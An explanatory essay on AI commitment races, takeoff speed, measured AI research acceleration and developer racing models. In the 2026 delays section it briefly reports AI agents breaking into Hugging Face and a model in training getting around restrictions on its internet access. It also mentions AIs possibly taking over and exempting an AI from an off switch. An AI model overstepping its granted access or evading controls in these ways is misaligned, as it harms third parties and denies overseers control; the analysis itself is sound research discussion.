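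An invented example shows what the agent would gain. Suppose, as before, that after reasoning for a time *t* the agent makes a sound commitment with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). While reasoning, it also runs a steady risk of learning of a rival's commitment, so the chance that it is still ignorant is e^(−*t*/*L*), where a larger *L* means safer reasoning. If the two chances are independent and *L* equals *T*, the agent's best chance of making a sound commitment while still ignorant is 25%, reached by stopping at about 0.7*T*. If it avoids dangerous thoughts well enough to make *L* ten times *T*, its best chance rises to about 72%, at 2.4*T*.

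Faster hardware would not change either percentage, because an agent that thinks twice as fast takes half the calendar time both to reach a sound policy and to accidentally discover its rivals' commitments.

Some useful thinking seems possible under these restrictions. An agent could study the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, or invent clauses for handling disagreements about fairness, without estimating what its rivals have done. It could also list the standards that a decent agent might hold. Making such a list might have prevented the war between the two AIs in Kokotajlo's story, and neither would need to know which standard the other had adopted to make it.

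But the two kinds of thinking would be hard to separate. An argument that persuades one agent that a certain split is fair may also persuade others that reason similarly, so the agent's own conclusions are evidence about the others' demands.

Prediction also doesn't require a full simulation. *Logical Time* describes a hitchhiker stranded in a desert who will be rescued only if an expert at reading faces judges the hitchhiker trustworthy. The expert relies on experience with other people, not a reconstruction of the hitchhiker's brain. Demski argues that a reasoner that has done relatively little computation can similarly forecast an agent that uses far more, by looking at similar agents in similar situations, as long as the agent has settled into reliable habits. The forecast can be wrong, but it may be accurate enough to influence a bargain.

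This weakens the argument that there are only two distant deadlines. An agent may learn a lot about its rivals without deciding to simulate them, and thinking for a long time won't necessarily make the agent unreadable.

Kokotajlo describes how an agent working out which exceptions to attach to its threats might accidentally realise that a certain type of agent will threaten it no matter what it commits to. If the first agent is inclined to give in, it will then add an exception for that type.

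Developers might try to prevent such accidents by using a separate program to screen the agent's reading and reasoning and delete anything about rivals' commitments. The program would have to recognise dangerous thoughts that its designers hadn't foreseen, and the agent might infer something from the gaps. A language model would also start at a disadvantage, because its training data would probably include a great deal about how people bargain and some of the published debate about commitment races. An agent that has learned too much could still try not to act on it, which is the aim of updateless decision rules.

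Managed ignorance therefore seems more likely to slow the leak of information than to stop it. Even if it worked perfectly, two agents could each spend a thousand years developing an admirable policy and then discover that their demands add up to more than there is to divide.

### When the calendar still matters

Ann can wear a blindfold to avoid learning that Ben has thrown out his steering wheel, but this doesn't slow his car. Similarly, if rivals share a world, one of them can take the factory site, the computer chips or the territory while the other is still thinking. The slower agent loses these resources even if it ignores messages about what its rival has done.

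In such a race, calendar time also affects when commitments become credible. Suppose two companies' agents each need an outside inspector to confirm that a commitment is binding, and each inspection takes a week. If one agent binds itself on 1 March, it can show proof on 8 March. The other agent has until then to think, commit or arrange not to see the proof. Slower inspections would give it more time, but would also make it more likely that both agents bind themselves before either can prove it has done so.

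Such rivals' ability to predict each other can also depend on dates. If a company publishes the learned numbers that make up its model, a rival can run a copy in mock negotiations and see what it demands. The rival can do this without a galaxy-sized computer or an understanding of how the model works. The release date determines when the rival can start learning, but what each side has learned by the time it commits still affects who gives way.

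Purely acausal races have no such dates. Two AIs in distant galaxies could commit a million years apart and still be equally early, if neither had predicted the other. Extra calendar time would help them only if they used it to think of better policies without learning too much about each other.

Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, argues that acausal interactions can matter a great deal. But AIs are much less certain to take part in acausal commitment races than to compete for chips. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that commitment races were a big problem, but thought they were more likely to be one if acausal trade is real. For AI agents that companies deploy in the near future, races that run on calendar time are more pressing.

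A hurried decision in one kind of race can also affect the other. Kokotajlo writes that going updateless is like making a whole set of commitments at once. An agent might hurriedly go updateless because a rival on Earth was about to commit, and so also bind itself in its dealings with agents that put it under no time pressure.

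## Does a faster takeoff leave less time to reflect?

A faster takeoff leaves less calendar time to reflect. If AI goes from human-level research to far beyond it in six weeks, no agent can spend a year thinking before the new balance of power takes shape. But an agent that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could fit more than a decade of human reasoning into those six weeks. Its rivals would think faster too, so the length of the takeoff doesn't by itself determine how hasty the agent's commitments would be.

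### A uniform speed-up cancels out

In the earlier illustration, the threat of pre-emption drove two rival agents to commit at 1.45*T*, where *T* is the time scale of reflection. The first commitment had a 76% chance of being sound.

Suppose *T* is ten days, so the agents are ready to commit after about two weeks. If both agents become ten times faster, *T* falls to one day and they are ready after a day and a half. They have done the same amount of thinking, and the chance of a sound commitment is still 76%. Calendar time doesn't matter here because the payoffs in the example depend only on how far the agents' thinking has progressed. Slowing both agents down again would give them more days, but they would do less thinking each day.

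The result holds only if everything that matters speeds up by the same factor, and some things probably wouldn't. Suppose an inspector needs one day to confirm that a commitment is binding. A tenfold speed-up that shortens *T* from ten days to one raises this delay from 0.1*T* to *T*. Suppose also that each agent commits at a random moment within the same period of length *T*. If they commit less than a day apart, neither can have seen proof of the other's commitment before making its own. The speed-up raises the chance of this from 19% to 100%, so the agents can no longer adapt to each other, even though they reflect as much as before.

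Agents that consult people face a different problem, because people don't answer any faster when the agents reason faster. If an agent's ten-day *T* consists of nine days of reasoning and one day of waiting for answers, making its reasoning ten times faster reduces its *T* to 1.9 days. A rival that never asks anyone goes from nine days to 0.9. Assuming, generously, that the rival reasons just as well without advice, by the time it has a 76% chance of making a sound commitment, the agent that consults people has a 73% chance in the slow case but only 50% in the fast one, where it could keep up by no longer asking.

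A slow human procedure can also protect reflection, if every agent has to go through it before committing. Suppose no commitment takes effect until a human board approves it, and the board first meets in 20 days. Agents with a *T* of ten days will have reflected for 2*T* by then, which gives them an 86% chance of a sound commitment. Agents with a *T* of one day will have reflected for 20*T*, which raises the chance to nearly 100%. The faster agents do better in this case, as long as they can revise their proposals until the meeting and cannot get around the board.

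AI agents might eventually be able to get around an approval board. In a written debate about takeoff speed between two AI safety researchers (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was "bureaucratic time". He expected such delays to continue until an AI could bypass the bureaucracy. An approval board would likewise stop slowing the race to make commitments once AI agents could bypass it.

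Norms raise a similar difficulty. AI agents could copy a published standard of fairness in seconds, but they would still need some reason to believe that others had adopted it and would keep to it. If that confidence comes from watching how others behave in real disputes, or from treaties and court decisions, it may take years to build. Agents that think faster will be ready to commit sooner, but a standard that could have prevented the war in Kokotajlo's story may spread no faster.

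How far thinking speed outruns these slower processes depends partly on how fast physical technology improves. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests measuring takeoff speed by progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, AI improves its own software for months while physical technology changes little, then invents in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself so explosively until it has also automated the physical work of making AI, so the takeoff lasts years and people see signs of it beforehand.

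On the fast view, there is therefore a period when agents think extremely fast but inspectors still have to travel to data centres. If agents can already bind themselves during that period, blind collisions like the one above become more likely. On the slow view, the means of checking commitments have more chance to improve alongside the agents.

### Power may come before skill at bargaining

An AI could face a bargain with very high stakes while still being bad at bargaining. It might gain power by writing software, breaking into computer systems or running a profitable business, none of which requires a sensible view of what counts as a fair demand. Pressure to commit early makes this more likely, because the agent may face its most important bargain long before its capabilities peak.

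Greater capability may not solve the problem either, because a negotiator's counterparts may be improving too. The best way to bargain also depends on whom one expects to bargain with, so two very capable AIs that have dealt with different counterparts could settle on incompatible methods.

Suppose an AI becomes able to make powerful, binding threats three capability doublings before it learns to choose them well. This dangerous gap lasts 12 months if each doubling takes four months, and three weeks if each takes one week.

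Whether the shorter gap is safer depends on how often serious disputes arise. If one arises every two months on average, the AI is almost certain to face at least one during the 12-month gap but has only a 29% chance of facing one during the three-week gap, so the faster takeoff is safer. But AIs that think faster may also make deals and quarrel faster. If disputes arise twice per doubling, the AI can expect six at either speed.

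An AI that knew about the gap could refuse to bind itself until the gap had closed. In the fast case it would wait only three weeks, but its rivals could make three doublings of progress in that time. Waiting could therefore put it as far behind as waiting a year would in the slow case.

A faster takeoff looks worse if an AI learns to bargain well before it can bind itself. If the gap is three doublings, the AI has a year to prepare in the slow case and three weeks in the fast one. It may do equally good thinking in both cases, but in the fast one its developers would have only three weeks to read its proposed policy, test it and ask other companies whether their agents could accept it.

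### Why task length is a poor guide

The four-month figure has some basis in measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo, who now also forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimated that this horizon doubles every 4 months, and Eli Lifland estimated every 4.5 months. Their previous estimate was 5.5 months.

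The trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less reliable, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

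But a trend in task length doesn't show when an AI will be able to bargain well. To place a task on the chart, METR needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded and an estimate of how long a person would take. Nobody has either for deciding which commitments an AI should make in a world with other AIs. Even for coding, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon an AI would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

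METR has begun to test work that relies more on judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update on public models, and its full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions is more like scoring a philosophical argument than fixing a bug.

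An agent's ability to commit credibly may change suddenly, because it depends partly on whether the agent has permission to edit its own code or control money, and on whether rivals can inspect it. A company could grant those permissions in an afternoon without making the model more capable.

Another problem, according to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), is that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of constant size. A one-point rise might reflect a large improvement at one place on the scale and a small one at another, so a doubling of task length needn't mean that anything else has doubled. The three doublings in the example above show how a gap shrinks as progress speeds up, but we can't tell from METR's chart how large the real gap is or which ability comes first.

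### From analogies to feedback loops

When Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated takeoff speed in 2021, they argued largely from analogies. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He expected very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI, and to change the world visibly. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. He agreed that weaker versions of the decisive system would exist, but thought they might exist only briefly, and compared them to the nuclear pile that was almost critical an hour before the first pile became critical.

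Even gradual takeoffs could be short. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes Tom Davidson's 2023 model of a gradual takeoff. His best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected it to become far superhuman one to twelve months later. Such a takeoff might give weaker AIs a few years to bargain with each other, but the most capable agents would have much less time.

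Later work has concentrated on feedback loops. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a loop in which AI writes better AI software, one in which it also designs better chips, and a full-stack loop in which it also builds the chips. The software loop doesn't need new factories, so it could run fastest at first. If it never starts or soon stalls, the other two could still begin more gradually and become very fast later.

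In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out when such loops would sustain themselves. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI speeds up AI progress even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. They focus on algorithmic efficiency (how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level). By one measure, this efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

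In their baseline model, progress accelerates by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency directly changes the rate of further improvement. It reflects whether good ideas are getting harder or easier to find. *c* is the percentage by which the same gain raises AI capability, and *b* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms.

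Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total, *a* + *bc*, is 0.8, so each gain in efficiency produces a less than proportional gain in the rate of improvement, and growth slows down. If AIs become more useful to researchers and *b* rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. They say this effect has been growing, but that shortages of data, computing power or human judgment could weaken the loop again. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

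*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that assumes AI has already fully automated software research. If AI also automates 5% of the work in other sectors, growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth can't literally happen, but the result shows how progress in several fields can combine to overcome diminishing returns.

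Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might get much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other useful work. If bargaining skill lags, a software explosion could make the dangerous gap longer. Suppose an AI would be able to make powerful threats in one year and bargain well in two, a gap of 12 months. If progress towards making threats doubles in speed and progress towards bargaining doesn't, the AI can make threats after six months but still needs two years to bargain well, so the gap grows to 18 months.

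### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct measurement of how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from a single company, Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff between August and October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

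On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

Anthropic's own published estimates had been below a twofold speed-up. According to the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its report on the Haiku 5.5 model and at least 1.5 times in its earlier report on Opus 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

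Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the evidence often had several plausible interpretations. The index also covers tasks with easily checked answers, which could exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

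Employees gave much larger estimates in informal polls, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, so the company speeds up by much less. Similarly, an agent that reasons faster could still have to wait for human advisers who work no faster than before.

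A twofold speed-up would shorten a two-year gap between two abilities to one year, if it applied to both. Shrinking a 12-month gap to three weeks would take a speed-up of about 17 times. So the measured change is still far from the fast case in the example, though that may change. METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

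### The spread of forecasts

METR's findings changed several forecasters' minds. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in his group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that everyone in the group now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

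Their forecast starts from METR's estimates, so it is not independent evidence that METR is right. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine their main conclusions.

The commentary *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and suggests that some people are overreacting. It also reports that Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2021, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. The positions in the 2021 debate are therefore no longer a good guide to what the participants expect.

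The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is much more sceptical. It argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AIs managing far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle with an 80% success rate in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than those trends predicted. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which evaluators choose partly because a machine can mark them. A high-stakes negotiation would be messier still, so this is some reason to expect bargaining skill to lag behind the benchmark trends.

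Most of these forecasts concern when an automated researcher will arrive, not how long a takeoff would last. A takeoff could start in 2027 and last for years because chips or experiments slow it down, or start in 2035 and last for weeks. The forecast dates have moved earlier, but someone who accepted all of them would still have to estimate how much research skill speeds up everything else.

### One leader or many rivals

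The speed of a takeoff also affects how many agents are competing when binding commitments become possible. If capability doubles every four months, a developer with a six-month lead is one and a half doublings ahead, or a factor of 2.8. If it doubles every week, the same lead is 26 doublings, or a factor of about 67 million. Power may not grow proportionally with capability, but Planned Obsolescence similarly argues that a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it amounted to a lead of centuries in military technology.

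Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many countries and industries. The table applies this to the earlier pre-emption example, assuming that the agents that don't go first split a payoff of 0.3 equally.

| Number of agents | Payoff to each follower | Chance that the first commitment is sound | Time spent reflecting |
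|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 99% | 4.6*T* |
| 2 | 0.30 | 76% | 1.45*T* |
| 4 | 0.10 | 65% | 1.04*T* |
| 11 | 0.03 | 61% | 0.93*T* |

The first rival takes away most of the thinking time. Further rivals make less difference, because nobody wants to lead while an unsound commitment is so likely that leading has a negative expected value. In this example, that is the case until about 0.89*T*. If each follower could still get 0.3 however many there were, adding more would not shorten the time at all.

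If a fast takeoff leaves one agent in control and a gradual one leaves several, the fast takeoff could give the winning agent more time to reflect, though everyone else would depend on what it decided. Before it won, while its lead was still small, the agent might need to make promises to human backers or threaten competitors, and some of those commitments could bind it long after it had time to reflect.

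The leader's rivals would be under pressure too. A rival that expects to be helpless in a month may decide to make its threat now, while it can still carry the threat out. So an approaching decisive lead could set off rushed commitments, even though a secure lead would make them unnecessary. This dangerous stage might pass almost unnoticed with a six-month lead and weekly doublings, but it might last for most of the takeoff if the lead is only a few days.

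One advantage of a gradual takeoff is that weaker AIs could practice by making many small deals. Their developers could see which commitments led to deadlock before the stakes became high. Agents could also build reputations, and a standard such as an even split might become familiar enough for strangers to expect it.

An AI can learn the wrong lessons from practice. One that has dealt mostly with people who back down may learn to demand more, and one that has often met bullies may learn to punish any demand it considers excessive. Small disputes are also a limited guide to large ones, because a negotiator may behave very differently when it could lose everything than when losing would do it little harm.

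Little public evidence shows whether one developer is getting further ahead of the rest. METR's report covers only Anthropic, as The Indian Express points out in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic told METR that it redacted information that could help other developers go faster, which suggests it thinks its methods would be useful to them. But its rivals are pursuing the same goal. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028.

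## Does competition between developers use up the time that remains?

Developers and governments decide when an AI agent is deployed, whether it can sign contracts, and what it is first taught about fairness, and they make these decisions while competing with one another. Even if a gradual takeoff left an agent years to think about bargaining, its developer could cut that time short by deploying it early or by locking in its bargaining rules before anyone had thought hard about them.

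### From a hurried company to a rash commitment

Suppose a developer plans eight weeks of tests for an agent that will negotiate on behalf of businesses, and saves the last three weeks for mock negotiations against agents with different ideas of fairness. Then a rival announces that it will release its own agent in five weeks. The developer still has time to check that its agent follows instructions and keeps secrets, but to match the rival's launch date it would have to drop the mock negotiations. If the agent punishes reasonable demands, customers may not notice until it negotiates with an agent that makes one.

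OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Developers would find it harder to drop mock negotiations if these documents had to include them.

Competition can also lead a company to let its agent make binding deals too soon. If a person takes a day to approve each deal, a rival whose agent can sign at once will win many of the deals where speed matters. The slower company may then let its own agent sign. This opens the agent's reflection window, whether or not the agent bargains well, and rivals that can already make binding commitments may close it quickly.

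Off switches come under similar pressure. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI's Control Room system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. But a government that wants to make its threats more credible might exempt an AI from such a switch, much as the Soviet Union automated its nuclear retaliation system, Perimeter.

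Even a well-meant rule can become a rash commitment if the developers who wrote it haven't thought about bargaining. A product team might train an agent to insist on a fair share and never give in to threats, but the training examples may determine by accident what the agent treats as fair and what it treats as a threat. If another company uses the same rule with different examples, the two agents could end up like the AIs in Kokotajlo's story. The rule may also carry over to a successor if the company trains one on the model's output. It could then block a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off.

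A developer with little time could instead tell its agent to ask a person before making any unfamiliar kind of binding commitment. That instruction is easy to write, but it slows the agent down and helps only if the person knows enough about commitment races to give a good answer.

All this is conjecture about how companies would behave. Economists and AI researchers have modelled the narrower question of how much safety a developer will give up to stay ahead.

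### How much safety a team gives up to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

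A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

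*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Teams become less careful as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams cut safety the most to make up for being behind. If all capabilities are public, the top team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A team that is barely ahead therefore gives up almost all its safety to stay ahead. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

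| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

If mock negotiations count as safety work, the model implies that only a developer with a comfortable lead will finish them. Developers might take even less care over bargaining than over safety in general. In the model, an unsafe AI immediately causes a disaster for its own team, but an AI with a bad bargaining policy might make money for years before it meets a rival that exposes the flaw.

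A newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), separates two reasons for racing. Developers want to win a prize, and each ignores most of the danger it creates for everyone else. Removing the contest for the prize leaves a 12% probability of catastrophe. If developers still compete but take full account of the danger they create, the probability is 33%. The exact figures depend on the model's calibration, but they suggest that making each company answer for the harm it causes would not be enough to end a dangerous race.

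The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety levels once and can't respond to a rival that slows down, though real developers might be able to.

### Why firms that want to stop may keep going

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

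Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed, and each can choose when to stop permanently. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

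Suppose each firm instantly sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational. A firm whose rival has stopped will also stop once the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the yearly percentage growth in profits from further development. Either firm can therefore end the race at that point by stopping, because it knows the other will see this and follow.

Competition can still raise the limit on how far firms develop the technology. With one set of numbers from the paper, both firms stop after 1.0 unit of development if each gets half the market no matter what it does. If better technology wins a larger share, the more advanced firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5 units.

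Fudenberg and Koh then add two complications. A firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, and the rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. In their model, trust is the probability that the rival is rational.

In the model's main example, if its unit of time is taken to be a year, a firm's own progress increases its profits at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress reduces them at 25%. If the race continues, disaster strikes after one year on average. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Stopping together immediately is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, racing until disaster is worth 1.18 years, and stopping alone while the rival never stops is worth 0.74 years.

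If a firm takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, the formulas give three ranges of trust.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may both stop at once, or may both race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms can both stop at once, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises |

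In the middle range, a rational firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. When the chance that the rival is rational is above 17%, the firm is willing to stop first because the rival is likely enough to notice and follow. If that chance is 50%, two rational firms race forever at most 4% of the time.

These thresholds are so low because the example makes stopping together more than eight times as valuable as racing. They aren't estimates of how much trust OpenAI and Anthropic would need.

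Better monitoring can at first make it impossible for firms to stop. The next table uses the same numbers and sets the chance that the rival is rational at 8.3%. It compares four options for a firm, again in years of current profit.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Stop now, if a rational rival does too | Race until there is proof that this rival has stopped | Stop first, if a rational rival follows on noticing | Never stop |
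|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 2 years | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, a firm that waits for proof is exposed to disaster for a long time, so it does better to stop now. With a two-year delay, waiting is a little better, because the firm avoids the mistake of stopping when its rival is crazy, and if the rival is rational, proof will arrive fairly soon. But the rival reasons the same way, so both wait for proof, neither stops, and disaster is certain.

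With a six-month delay, stopping first becomes slightly better than never stopping, because a rational rival will notice quickly and follow. At this level of trust, both firms can agree to stop at once only if the average delay is at least about 2.3 years, and stopping first is worthwhile only if the delay is below about seven months. Between those values, the firms race until disaster. Even at six months, the paper's bound allows a chance of about 90% that two rational firms race forever.

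In *Import AI 468*, Clark concludes from the paper that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their work and others to verify it. This conclusion follows if verification becomes fast enough, but a modest improvement in verification between companies that barely trust each other could make things worse.

Secrecy about capabilities causes a separate problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. The danger begins when the leading technology outruns safety. Firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace if they can hide what they have built until they deploy it. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about secrecy, but the teams in their model could use information about each other only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can respond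 to each other over time can also use that information to slow down together.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI's power to bind itself. Two companies might each prefer to withhold that power as long as the other did too. But a private change to an agent's permissions would probably be harder for a rival to detect than a halt in building ever larger models.

A commitment may also stay dangerous after the race ends. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers a case in which the risk from a technology persists after both firms stop. Firms then hold back only if further progress would increase the risk, and a higher background risk makes them race longer because they have less to lose. Companies whose AIs had already made dangerous threats might therefore be less careful about further threats.

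### What the delays of 2026 show

Several developers delayed the training and release of models in 2026, despite intense competition. This is only indirect evidence about bargaining commitments, because a model can still find customers if it is released two months late, whereas a rival may claim most of what is at stake while an agent waits that long to commit.

In February, Anthropic weakened a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the rule in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team's lead determines how cautious it can be without falling behind.

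OpenAI paused training twice. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, said the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned run. In September, a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

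In late September, OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. At the time, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), others in the industry were pushing to slow development until safety measures caught up. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was dissatisfied with the earlier version partly because it wasn't good enough at staying within its scope and authorization. An agent with that fault could also make commitments its company never approved when bargaining.

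So a leading developer could give up weeks of training and postpone a release by nearly two months despite competition. But OpenAI paused training after security failures that were hard to ignore. An agent with a bad bargaining policy might give no such warning before its first serious dispute.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI was much like a firm in *Racing to Ruin* that has to decide whether to stop first, except that OpenAI could restart, and did so on 1 October. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can restart, the threat of restarting might help them stop early, but it might also keep them racing past the usual limit.

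Anthropic's delay in the autumn is better evidence that a company can slow down without an emergency. Amodei had called for the industry to pace itself in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, argued that the size of AI's risks depends on its builders' choices. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, though smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports, and presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

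Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, writes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, particularly since the essay covered much else, but it does not suggest that investors expected a six-week delay to cripple the company.

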